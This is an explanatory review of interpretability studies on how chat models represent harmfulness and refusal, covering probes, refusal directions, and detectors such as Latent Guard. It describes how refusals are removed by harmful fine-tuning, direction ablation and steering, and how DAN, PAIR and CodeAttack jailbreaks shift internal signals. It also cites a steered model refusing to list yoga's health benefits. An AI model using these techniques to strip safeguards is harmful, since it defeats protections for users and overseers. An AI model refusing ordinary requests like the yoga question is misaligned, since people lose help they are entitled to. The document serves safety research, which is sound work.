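# Harmfulness recognition inside language models that have stopped refusing

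## How recognition and refusal are measured inside a model

Companies and research groups that release chat models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for malware or for help with weapons. A refusal usually opens with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Anyone who can train the model further can remove this behaviour with a few dozen to a few hundred harmful requests, each paired with a helpful answer. When refusals disappear, the model may have lost the internal difference between a request for a computer virus and a request for a sorting function, or the difference may remain but no longer affect the answer. Researchers look for this difference with probes, which are simple classifiers that they train on the model's internal state, and they often find that it is still there.

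In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three code-writing models, each on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. Afterwards the models fulfilled about 97 to 98 percent of the cybersecurity requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful test requests. This percentage is called the attack success rate. Yet a probe could still separate harmful from harmless requests, scoring above 0.97 in the later layers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Its scores were nearly the same before and after training.

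Whether the model still recognises harm depends on what "recognise" means. In the sense that makes the result interesting, harmfulness recognition is an internal difference between harmful and harmless requests that reflects their harm and that the model can use. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses a weaker definition, under which recognition is whatever lets a linear probe tell the two groups apart. This is easy to test, but a model can meet the definition without using the difference for anything.

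### Fine-tuning, layers and hidden states

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, shifting its weights so that the example answers become more probable.

Many of the experiments use a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction alongside them. For an original weight matrix $W_0$, the model then computes with

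$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 16$, the correction to it holds 131,072, which is less than one percent.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open model, has 32. At each layer, the model holds one vector for each token, called the token's hidden state, which is typically a few thousand numbers long. Each layer adds to it the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network that works on that token alone. Attention in these models cannot use later tokens, so a hidden state can reflect only the text up to and including its own token.

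### Two places to read

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start. Researchers therefore have two natural places to read the model's hidden states. The first is the last instruction token, which is the final token of the user's own text, such as the question mark in "How do I pick a lock?" The second is the last prompt token, which is the final token of the template before the model starts to answer. This token is the same for every request, so any difference between hidden states there must come from the text before it.

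The model has read the whole request by both positions, but the two are not interchangeable. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) deleted the template's closing tokens and gave three chat models harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from 100 to 85.3 percent for Llama 2, from 98 to 81.3 percent for Qwen2, and from 96 to 58.9 percent for Llama 3. Part of what produces a refusal apparently forms only after the user's text ends.

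Most earlier work read activations only at or near the last prompt token, as did Tian and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues later argued that harmfulness stands out at the last instruction token and refusal at the last prompt token. If they are right, two studies of the same model can measure different things just because they read activations a few tokens apart.

### Probes and AUC

An invented example with two numbers per hidden state, in place of thousands, shows the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful requests have the hidden states (7, 1) and (3, 9), and two harmless ones have (1, 3) and (3, −1). A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the harmful requests score 5 and 9 and the harmless ones 3 and 1. A threshold of 4 separates them. A logistic probe, the kind Tian and colleagues used, also turns the distance from the threshold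 into a probability of harm:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score} - 4)}}$$

A score of 5 gives 0.73, and a score of 1 gives 0.05.

An algorithm finds the weights and the threshold from labelled requests. When each hidden state has thousands of numbers and there are only 600 requests, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so high accuracy on the training requests isn't evidence that the probe has found a real pattern. Tian and colleagues used 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. They trained the probe on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth held out each time until every request had been tested.

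The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold. The example contains four such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in all four, so the AUC is 1.0. If a third harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, scored 6, it would rank above the harmful request at 5 but below the one at 9. The harmful request would then score higher in five of six pairs, for an AUC of 0.83.

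### Fixed and refitted probes

To study a fine-tuned model, a researcher can train a new probe on its hidden states (a refitted probe) or apply the original model's probe unchanged (a fixed probe). Tian and colleagues refitted theirs, which allows a probe to find a difference wherever it now lies, even where the original model had none. They therefore claim only that the information remains readable, and say that the result does not prove that the original safety mechanism is unchanged.

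Keeping the probe fixed makes the test harder, because the old weights must still work. A failure is hard to interpret, since the information may have moved to a place where a refitted probe would find it. A success also needs careful interpretation, because the AUC can stay high even when the old threshold no longer works. Suppose fine-tuning lowers every score in the example by 6. The harmful requests now score −1 and 3, and the harmless ones −3 and −5. Both harmful requests still score above both harmless ones, so the AUC is still 1.0. But every score is below the old threshold of 4, so the probe classifies all four requests as harmless and gets the two harmful ones wrong.

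Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples each and applied fixed probes in 72 measurements. The AUC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995, but accuracy at the old threshold was 0.60 or lower in 49 of the 72. A model's later layers may well depend on the level of a signal and not only on how it ranks requests. If so, a high AUC could coexist with a signal too weak to have any effect.

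### Directions and steering

A simpler way to find a difference between two groups requires no training. Take the average hidden state of the harmful requests and subtract the average hidden state of the harmless ones:

$$d = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

In the example, the averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), which are the probe weights from before.

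A direction also allows an experiment that a probe alone does not. A probe can pick up a difference that has no effect on the model's output. Steering tests for an effect by changing the hidden states while the model runs. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless state (1, 3) gives (4, 7) and raises its score from 3 to 8. If the model then declines a harmless request, the direction has some influence on refusal. The opposite experiment removes a direction altogether by subtracting however much of it each hidden state contains:

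$$h' = h - (\hat{d} \cdot h)\,\hat{d}$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the direction scaled to length 1. The harmful state (7, 1) has a score of 5, so the formula subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (4, −3), whose score is 0. Tian and colleagues steered a single layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct against refusal and raised the attack success rate on 30 requests from about 10 to 63 percent.

The formula above gives a harmfulness direction. The same formula gives a refusal direction when applied to refused requests minus accepted ones, as in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). But a well-behaved chat model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so both calculations compare nearly the same groups, and it is unclear whether the resulting direction represents harmfulness or refusal.

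### The single refusal direction of 2024

That ambiguity affects the result that most of this work builds on. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged hidden states over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and every closing token of the template, which produced many candidate directions. They kept the one that worked best in both kinds of steering while changing the model's other behaviour least.

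They then removed that direction at all layers and all tokens and gave the models 100 new harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these before the removal but refused far fewer after it. Adding the direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests more often. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

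Removing one direction out of thousands of possible ones switches refusal off. Arditi and colleagues computed this direction from harmful and harmless requests and chose it for its effect on refusal, but they acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

A model's measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Arditi and colleagues searched replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and had a separate model judge whether the content was harmful. Lee and colleagues compared two measures of this kind on 91,090 replies to harmful requests and found 9,653 disagreements. In most of these, the reply contained no recognisable refusal but the judging model rated it safe. Tian and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in a model they had fine-tuned on harmful code. They picked out 32 requests to which the model was at least 90 percent likely to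 open with a refusal, and it went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them.

### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) refined this picture in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* by searching for directions with optimisation instead of averaging. In every model they tested, they found cones of directions, spanning up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal to some extent. Directions at right angles to each other were not necessarily independent, since removing one could weaken another in later layers. They still found several when they required directions that did not affect each other in this way. In one small model, removing four or more of these together stopped refusals more effectively than removing the averaged direction.

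The direction measured also depends on the kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Steering along any of them raised refusals in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction was more selective, since the model still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

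Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, reached a compatible result in two fairly small models. Any one of several directions was enough to control safety refusals. When the refusals came from an instruction to decline everything, even five dimensions were not enough to control them.

Having several refusal features gives models little backup. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) accept that refusal involves several features, but removing the single averaged direction still sharply raised the attack success rate in all four models they tested. A possible reason, which Labunets (2026) gives in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, is that refusals in training data tend to open with the same few words, which pushes the hidden states for very different requests in the same direction.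 More varied openings made refusal harder to remove, though the evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters.

### What could change when refusals vanish

The simplest summary of these measurements is a rule that no real model follows exactly. Let $s$ be the strength of the internal signal that a request is harmful, $a$ the strength of the link from that signal to refusal, and $b$ the model's general readiness to answer whatever the request. The model refuses when

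$$a \times s > b$$

With $s = 9$, $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, the model refuses. Fine-tuning could remove this refusal in three ways. It could damage the representation of harm, lowering $s$ to 2. It could weaken the link, lowering $a$ to 0.3 and the product to 2.7. Or it could increase the readiness to answer, raising $b$ to 12, which is plausible when every training example answers a request in full. These changes can also occur together.

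Refusal rates cannot distinguish these cases. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that when harmful requests are encoded, a degraded representation and a disrupted use of it would produce the same behaviour. Its attempt to separate the two with a transferred probe failed. Even a probe that works perfectly measures only $s$, so deciding among the three changes also requires experiments that act on $a$ and $b$.

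## Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in chat models

A chat model sometimes answers a harmful request, and sometimes refuses a harmless one because of an alarming word. These mistakes can help show whether its hidden states represent harm separately from refusal. Zhao and colleagues used such mistakes to study Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. They conclude that the models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and that training a model to comply hardly changes its representation of harm. The first conclusion has fairly good support in these models, but the second rests on one short experiment with some important details missing.

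### Which group the mistakes join

Zhao and colleagues collected harmful and harmless requests, including examples of each that a model accepted and examples that it refused. The harmless requests that it refused came from XSTest, a set of harmless requests containing words such as "kill" or "strangle". Llama 3, for example, would not answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about a trading strategy.

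At each layer, averaging the hidden states of refused harmful requests and, separately, of accepted harmless ones gives two centres. The model's mistakes, which were accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones, were then compared with both centres. At the last instruction token, where the user's text ends, these requests tended to lie closer to the centre that matched their actual harmfulness. At the last prompt token, just before the model's answer begins, accepted harmful requests lay closer to the other accepted requests, and refused harmless requests lay closer to the other refused ones. Requests seem to group by harm at the first position and by the model's response at the second.

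The same check, averaged over layers 9 to 20, was also run on two tokens before the end of the user's text and on every closing token of the template. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mistake fell on the correct side in all three models.

To score a single request, they compare its hidden state with the two centres at each layer and average over all $L$ layers:

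$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}}\right)\right]$$

Here $h^l$ is the hidden state at the last instruction token in layer $l$, and the two $\mu^l$ are the centres in that layer. If a request's hidden state has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the harmful centre and 0.7 to the harmless one, the request scores 0.1 in that layer. A positive average across layers means the request's hidden states are, on average, more similar to the harmful centres than to the harmless ones. A second score, $\Delta_{\text{refuse}}$, has the same form but uses the last prompt token and the centres of refused and accepted requests.

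Zhao and colleagues call the first score the model's "belief" that a request is harmful. The score is a difference between two cosines, so "harmfulness score" is a safer name. On Llama 2, harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative scores. Many of the harmful requests it accepted had positive scores, but some did not.

Zhao and colleagues themselves raise an obvious objection to the flip between the two tokens. The last prompt token may also represent harm, and the model may misjudge some harmful requests as harmless. That misjudgment would explain both why the model accepts those requests and why they group with the harmless ones. Grouping alone can't rule this out.

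Another difficulty is that the accepted harmful requests were partly different at the two token positions. For the last instruction token, a harmful request counted as accepted if the model answered it with the template's closing tokens removed, and models answer many ordinary harmful requests this way. For the last prompt token, the researchers needed harmful requests that the model answers even with the full template. They found almost none in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two standard sets, so they also used Sorry-Bench, which has 44 categories, including some that models often answer. If the models represent the Sorry-Bench requests as less harmful, some of the flip comes from the requests rather than the position.

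### Two directions that both cause refusals

Steering offers a more direct test. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. They computed the refusal direction much as Arditi and colleagues had. Both directions come from comparing mostly the same groups of requests, so they differ mainly in the token used.

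Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests makes Llama 3 refuse them. The harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94 percent of the requests, and the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where it refused all of them. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models use the harm signal when deciding whether to refuse, but that it is not always enough to cause a refusal. In the rule from the previous section, $a \times s > b$, raising $s$ has little effect when the link $a$ is weak.

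In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. New requests that the model refused had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and accepted ones had −0.14. Two random directions in Llama 2's 4,096-dimensional hidden space typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, so the overlap between the harmfulness and refusal directions is small but probably not zero.

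A low cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers read the two directions at different tokens, and a model may represent the same concept differently from one token to the next. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed two harmfulness directions in the newer Qwen2.5-7B, one from the end of the request and one from the first 32 tokens of the reply. Both should represent harm, yet their cosine was 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27. Two refusal directions had cosines of 0.10 and 0.30 at those layers. If two directions for the same concept can have cosines this low, a cosine of 0.1 between harmfulness and refusal doesn't show that they are different concepts.

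### The reply-inversion task

Steering on ordinary requests can't show whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal either, because the model will refuse a harmless request whether steering makes it represent the request as harmful or makes it refuse directly. The reply-inversion task separates these effects by using a question whose answer should shift one way under harmfulness steering and the opposite way under refusal steering.

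Zhao and colleagues use a request for a cake recipe as an example in their slides. The new prompt states that the user wants to make a cake, asks "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model answers "No". If a direction makes the cake request look harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". If the direction only pushes the model towards words of refusal, the answer should stay "No", since "No" is such a word.

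| Direction added | Effect on a harmless request | Effect on the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model answers it | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | More refusals | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | More refusals | Mostly stays "No" |

The main results come from Qwen2, which answers "Certainly" when asked whether a request to make a bomb is harmful. Subtracting the harmfulness direction moved such answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results were similar for two other wordings of the question, about wrongdoing and about ethical standards, and for Llama 3 with its own wording. The researchers chose wordings to suit each model because the models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

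This is causal evidence because the researchers kept the text the same and changed only the hidden states, so the change in the answer must come from the steering. If both directions represented the same thing, they would affect the answer about the cake in the same way. Only the harmfulness direction moves it from "No" to "Certainly", even though both directions make the model refuse ordinary requests.

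A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, because the model has still answered. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction may be shallow, in that it makes the model produce words with a refusing meaning, and the prompt determines which words. They expected that if the prompt did not dictate the two possible answers, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes reply with something like "No".

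If the refusal direction pushes the model towards the word "No", the model would keep answering "No" even if it had started to classify the cake as harmful, so the answer doesn't show that the classification stayed the same. The two kinds of steering were also applied to different tokens. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt, including the closing ones from which the answer starts, because it had almost no effect on Qwen2 when added to the instruction tokens alone.

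That failed attempt is some of the better evidence for their claim, because a direction that represented harm should have worked there, as the harmfulness direction did. In a separate comparison that treated the token positions equally, the researchers computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction at each of several tokens and added each one only to the tokens before the question. On both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last instruction token changed the answers most.

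These models contain a direction that changes their answers to questions about harm and is different from the direction that triggers refusals. It may represent harm or something broader, such as anything disreputable. The questions used can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the answers to all of them would change in either case.

### Different kinds of harm

The harmfulness direction can differ between types of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for the categories in CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted by type. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89.

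The differences also affected behaviour. For harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, the researchers subtracted various harmfulness directions in the reply-inversion task, which should move the answers to "No". The category's own direction produced "No" every time at its best layer. The direction for adult content did equally well, but the one for political campaigning produced "No" only 32 percent of the time, and the direction averaged over all categories 52 percent. Qwen2, at least, seems to represent harm as a family of related directions, and an average can miss much of what matters for one category.

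The last prompt token holds a good deal of information about the kind of harm, even though the refusal directions are very similar. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports a linear readout trained on hidden states at that token to distinguish ten harm categories, using harmful requests only. Its average AUC on 982 test requests was 0.937, compared with 0.497 when the labels were shuffled. Even in the first layer, the average was 0.903. This is compatible with the similarity of the refusal directions, because an average direction records what the requests in a category have most in common, while a trained readout can use small differences that the average hides. The result rules out a strict division of harm and refusal between the two tokens, and the evidence supports little more than the claim that one represents mainly harm and the other mainly refusal.

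### The score as a detector

If a model's hidden states indicate harm even in requests that the model accepts, a developer could use them to catch those requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector for this, called Latent Guard. It computes the harmfulness score using centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and flags any request that scores above zero. The figures below give the percentage of requests it classified correctly.

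| Test requests | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted by the model | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Harmless, refused by the model | 100.0 | 78.5 | 91.6 |
| Jailbreak with an added nonsense suffix | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Jailbreak by persuasion | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Jailbreak by role-play template | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals without changing its weights. The first row is the most relevant to compliance with plain requests. On Llama 2, the detector still scores almost every accepted harmful request as harmful, but it misses 45 percent of them on Qwen2 and 41 percent on Llama 3. For those missed requests, the measurements give no evidence that the model recognised the harm and complied anyway, and it may have failed to recognise the harm.

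These figures are still better than guessing. Averaging the first two rows gives 73 percent for Qwen2, 69 percent for Llama 3 and 97 percent for Llama 2, while a detector that flagged requests at random would average 50 percent, however many it flagged. The accepted harmful requests are also hard to detect. Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify unsafe text, caught 59.4 percent of them on Qwen2, slightly more than Latent Guard, and only 37.3 percent on Llama 3.

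The accepted harmful requests in this test came from Sorry-Bench, which also supplied requests for the last prompt token in the grouping experiment. On Qwen2, nearly half of these accepted requests fall on the harmless side at the last instruction token as well. The worry about the choice of requests was therefore justified, at least for this model, because some accepted harmful requests look harmless at both positions, as they would if the model had misjudged them. The detector did this poorly even though the pool for the harmful centre included Sorry-Bench requests that the models had refused.

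The method did worse on unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to a chatbot, the Qwen2 version caught 34.0 percent of the unsafe messages and cleared 80.1 percent of the safe ones. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7 percent but cleared only 35.3 percent. The average of the two rates is 57 percent for Qwen2 and 54 percent for Llama 2, close to guessing, while Llama Guard 3 reaches 70 percent. On a set of texts that OpenAI published for testing content filters, the Qwen2 version caught 21.5 percent of the sexual content. Adding 50 examples of that category to the harmful centre raised this to 94.1 percent.

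So the hidden states contained information that separated the sexual content, but the original centres were in the wrong place to capture it. That fits the finding that harm has several directions. Zhao and colleagues note that Llama 2's category directions resemble one another more than the other two models' do, which may be why one centre works so well for Llama 2. The strongest evidence that a model recognises harm in requests it accepts thus comes from Llama 2, the oldest of the three models.

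### Fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful examples

All the experiments so far used models that still refuse most harmful requests. To test what remains when refusals are trained away, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models to comply. They generated the training replies by steering the models themselves against the refusal direction on harmful requests and collecting the compliant replies. The fine-tuning used between 50 and 400 request-reply pairs and trained only on the reply in each pair.

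The fine-tuned models began to accept harmful requests that they had not seen in training. Yet the harmfulness score of those requests at the last instruction token stayed almost the same, even as the number of fine-tuning examples grew, so Latent Guard would still flag them. The researchers infer that fine-tuning mainly affects the style of the response and has limited impact on the model's internal representation of harmfulness.

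How much this shows depends on which model supplied the centres, which Zhao and colleagues do not state. If they kept the original model's centres, the test resembles a fixed probe, and the harmful requests stayed in nearly the same place relative to those centres, so the old threshold of zero still worked. That would be a stronger result than the fixed-probe results of Lee and colleagues, where the ranking of requests survived but the threshold often failed. If they recomputed the centres after fine-tuning, the test resembles a refitted probe, and the requests could have moved a long way as long as the harmful and harmless groups remained about as far apart. The claim that Latent Guard survives fine-tuning fits the first reading better, since a deployed detector would normally keep its centres, but that is a guess about the method.

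The test also reports scores only for harmful requests. Constant scores for these requests would not show that the model still recognizes harmfulness, because fine-tuning could have raised the scores of harmless requests to the same level. A comparison with harmless requests would have settled this.

The training data may also have made the attack mild. Replies that a model wrote itself are already close to what it would say, so learning them probably changes the weights less than learning someone else's replies. Zhao and colleagues claim robustness only to the narrow attack they tested. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out that if fine-tuning has damaged a model's representation of harm, the model needs more or better safety data, but if fine-tuning has only disrupted how the model uses that representation, the repair should target that use.

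Zhao and colleagues also found that a direction taken from the fine-tuned model still worked as a refusal direction. This complicates the result, because if harmfulness and refusal are separate, and fine-tuning removes refusals but leaves recognition intact, one would expect the refusal representation to change. At the last prompt token, they subtracted the representations of accepted harmless requests from those of harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now accepted, and used the difference for steering. Adding it in the middle layers made the model refuse harmless requests at a high rate, similar to the rate for the original refusal direction. The effect weakened only slightly as the number of training examples rose.

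The model accepted both groups of requests in that comparison, but the groups still differed at the last prompt token, and that difference could still trigger refusals. If the token held only the decision to accept or refuse, the groups should have looked alike there, and any difference between them should have had no particular connection with refusal. In the researchers' own data, fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour but left its representations of both harmfulness and refusal largely intact, which doesn't fit the simple account that fine-tuning erases refusal and spares harmfulness.

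At the last prompt token, the accepted harmful requests already have the difference, on average, by construction. The fine-tuned model still answers them, yet adding the same difference to harmless requests leads to refusals. This may be because the steering was stronger, since Zhao and colleagues added directions to all tokens of the request in their earlier experiments, not just the final one. They may also have steered the original model, as their description doesn't specify which model they used. If they steered the fine-tuned model, the result suggests that fine-tuning kept the route to refusal but made it harder to trigger. In the rule $a \times s > b$, that would be a higher $b$ or a smaller $a$, with $s$ roughly unchanged.

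### Newer and larger models

The three models are small (7 or 8 billion parameters) and date from 2023 and 2024. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and warn that it may not carry over to larger models. Chua and colleagues repeated the geometric part of the analysis on newer models, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests and reading the two directions at the same two positions.

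In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in layers 20 to 28. This makes the steering experiments harder to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues got their best results on the closely related Llama 3 at layers 9 and 11. If the two models are similar internally, the harmfulness direction that made Llama 3 refuse 94 percent of harmless requests came from a depth where harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart.

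In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 across most layers, which appears to replicate the separation cleanly. This is hard to reconcile with Chua and colleagues' comparison of five model families, each at a layer chosen by the same rule. They list Qwen and Mistral as the families in which the two directions are most entangled at the prompt, and Llama and Gemma as the ones with the clearest separation. They conclude that separation at the prompt depends on the model family, and that separation during the reply is the more consistent finding. They also extended the work to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. In Llama, the measure they use to find layers with well-separated directions followed nearly the same curve at 8 and 70 billion parameters after adjusting for the number of layers.

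Jailbreaks provide another test, since they too get a model to accept harmful requests. Among the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues examined, the refusal score was generally negative, while the harmfulness score stayed high for some prompts. Persuasion was partly an exception: some persuasive rewrites also made the harmfulness score negative, so those requests looked harmless to the model. Chua and colleagues found a similar variety in Llama-3.1-8B with three other attacks:

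- DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted persona, lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal in place.
- PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, made the harmfulness signal negative but left the refusal signal active.
- CodeAttack, which hides the request in program code, lowered both signals.

The two signals can move independently, which supports the idea that they are different. The PAIR result is also a problem for the usual reading of the refusal signal. In these successful jailbreaks, the model complied even though the refusal direction was active at the last prompt token, so that direction doesn't measure the final decision.

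The harm signal often returned once the model began to reply. Over the first 32 tokens, hidden states from DAN and PAIR grouped with those from plainly harmful replies, and those from CodeAttack moved part of the way towards them. By then the model is processing its own harmful text, so it has recognised harm in its answer, but not necessarily in the request. Chua and colleagues use both signals to train models in which harmfulness and refusal rise together.

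Newer models may also make fewer of the mistakes that the original test depends on. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) includes a detector that relies only on refusal words such as "sorry" and "I cannot". The detector caught harmful queries at similar rates on three models, but wrongly flagged many more harmless ones on Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B than on Qwen3 8B. If refusal follows harm more closely in Qwen3, researchers will find fewer cases in which it refuses a harmless query or answers a harmful one.

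None of the five model families that Chua and colleagues compared consists of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Zhao and colleagues counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), which studies a reasoning model built on Llama 8B, reports that this method is less reliable for reasoning models. Repeating the steering experiments on them would therefore first require a better way to count refusals.

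## Models fine-tuned on harmful examples, read with fixed and refitted probes

Two other studies make clear which model the probe was trained on, unlike Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning test. The two studies' results seem to conflict. One found that a fixed probe lost much of its accuracy in the upper layers of a fine-tuned Llama 2, but the other found that refitted probes worked as well after fine-tuning as before on three newer models.

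### A fixed probe on Llama 2

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, removed refusals from Llama 2 Chat 7B in two ways. They trained one copy on 10 harmful requests with compliant answers, and another on 10 conversations that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. GPT-4 then rated the replies to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful). The average rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5 for both copies, and about three quarters of the replies scored 5. To compare the copies internally, the researchers picked versions with nearly equal scores, so a difference in compliance is unlikely to explain any internal differences.

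They first traced where information about harm travels in the original model. They wrote 55 pairs of requests that differed in only a few words, like "How can I make a bomb" and "How can I make a pie". Using a method called activation patching, they copied individual hidden states from the harmful request into the model's processing of the harmless one and measured how far the answer moved from "Sure" towards "Sorry". The information reached the template tokens after the request at about layer 10 and the last prompt token at about layer 14. In their account, the model turns it into a signal to refuse in later layers.

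Leong and colleagues used a harmfulness direction from the original model as their probe, computing it at the last prompt token in every layer. They found the direction using half of a set of 110 harmful and 110 harmless requests, and tested it on the other half. They also tested it on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones from another source.

In the original model, the direction separated the two groups well from about layer 14 to the last layer. It did almost as well in the obedient-assistant copy. In the copy trained on harmful examples, it stayed accurate at layers 14 to 16, but its accuracy dropped sharply after about layer 19. The two copies complied about equally, so a model can lose its refusals without a large change in what a fixed probe measures.

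The researchers also measured how far the hidden states moved. Training on harmful examples moved the states of harmful requests much further than those of harmless ones, while the identity change moved both groups by about the same distance. Leong and colleagues infer that the identity change moved the states at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Equal distances alone don't establish this, because adding the same vector to every state would move both groups equally even if the vector pointed along that direction. The probe results support the inference better because the researchers scored the probe by F1 as well as AUC. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the threshold, so a large common shift along the harmfulness direction should have lowered it.

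The copies also differed in their first words. A model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Training on harmful examples lowered the logits of refusal words by 7.0 on average, and the identity change lowered them by 3.9. Both raised the logits of compliant openings by about 4.

After training on harmful examples, "Sorry" fell by 10.3 and "Here" rose by 3.7, a relative change of 14, which cut the odds of "Sorry" against "Here" by a factor of about 1.2 million. The identity change produced a relative change of 9.6, which cut the odds by a factor of about 15,000. In the rule $a \times s > b$, both copies seem to have a higher readiness to answer, $b$. The copy trained on harmful examples also seems to have a smaller $a \times s$, because the signal $s$ is weaker in the upper layers,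 the link $a$ is weaker, or both.

### Refitted probes on newer models

Tian and colleagues got a different result with refitted probes. After harmful fine-tuning, the share of HarmBench's cybersecurity requests that their three models fulfilled rose from 8.08 to 98.48 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 25.25 to 96.97 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 30.81 to 97.47 percent for Llama-3.2-3B.

The refitted probes nevertheless kept their AUC above 0.97 in the later layers, where the fixed probe had failed on Llama 2. The fine-tuning examples came from a general collection of harmful requests, and the probes used cybersecurity requests held out of fine-tuning, so the models had not simply memorised the requests that the probes separated.

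Tian and colleagues also calculated the probability that a reply to a harmful request would open with one of 22 refusal phrases, for the three models above plus DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Mistral-7B. After fine-tuning, it fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. The requests came from the same collection as those used for the probes. So at the last prompt token, from which a model predicts the first word of its reply, the models' internal states still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but the models would rarely begin a refusal.

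The change in first words appears well before the last layer. Tian and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to hidden states from earlier layers. In the original Llama-3.1-8B, "cannot" appears among the predicted words from about layer 18. After harmful fine-tuning, "Sure" and "here" appear instead, from about layer 20. Llama 2 7B has the same number of layers, and its fixed probe began to fail at about the same depth.

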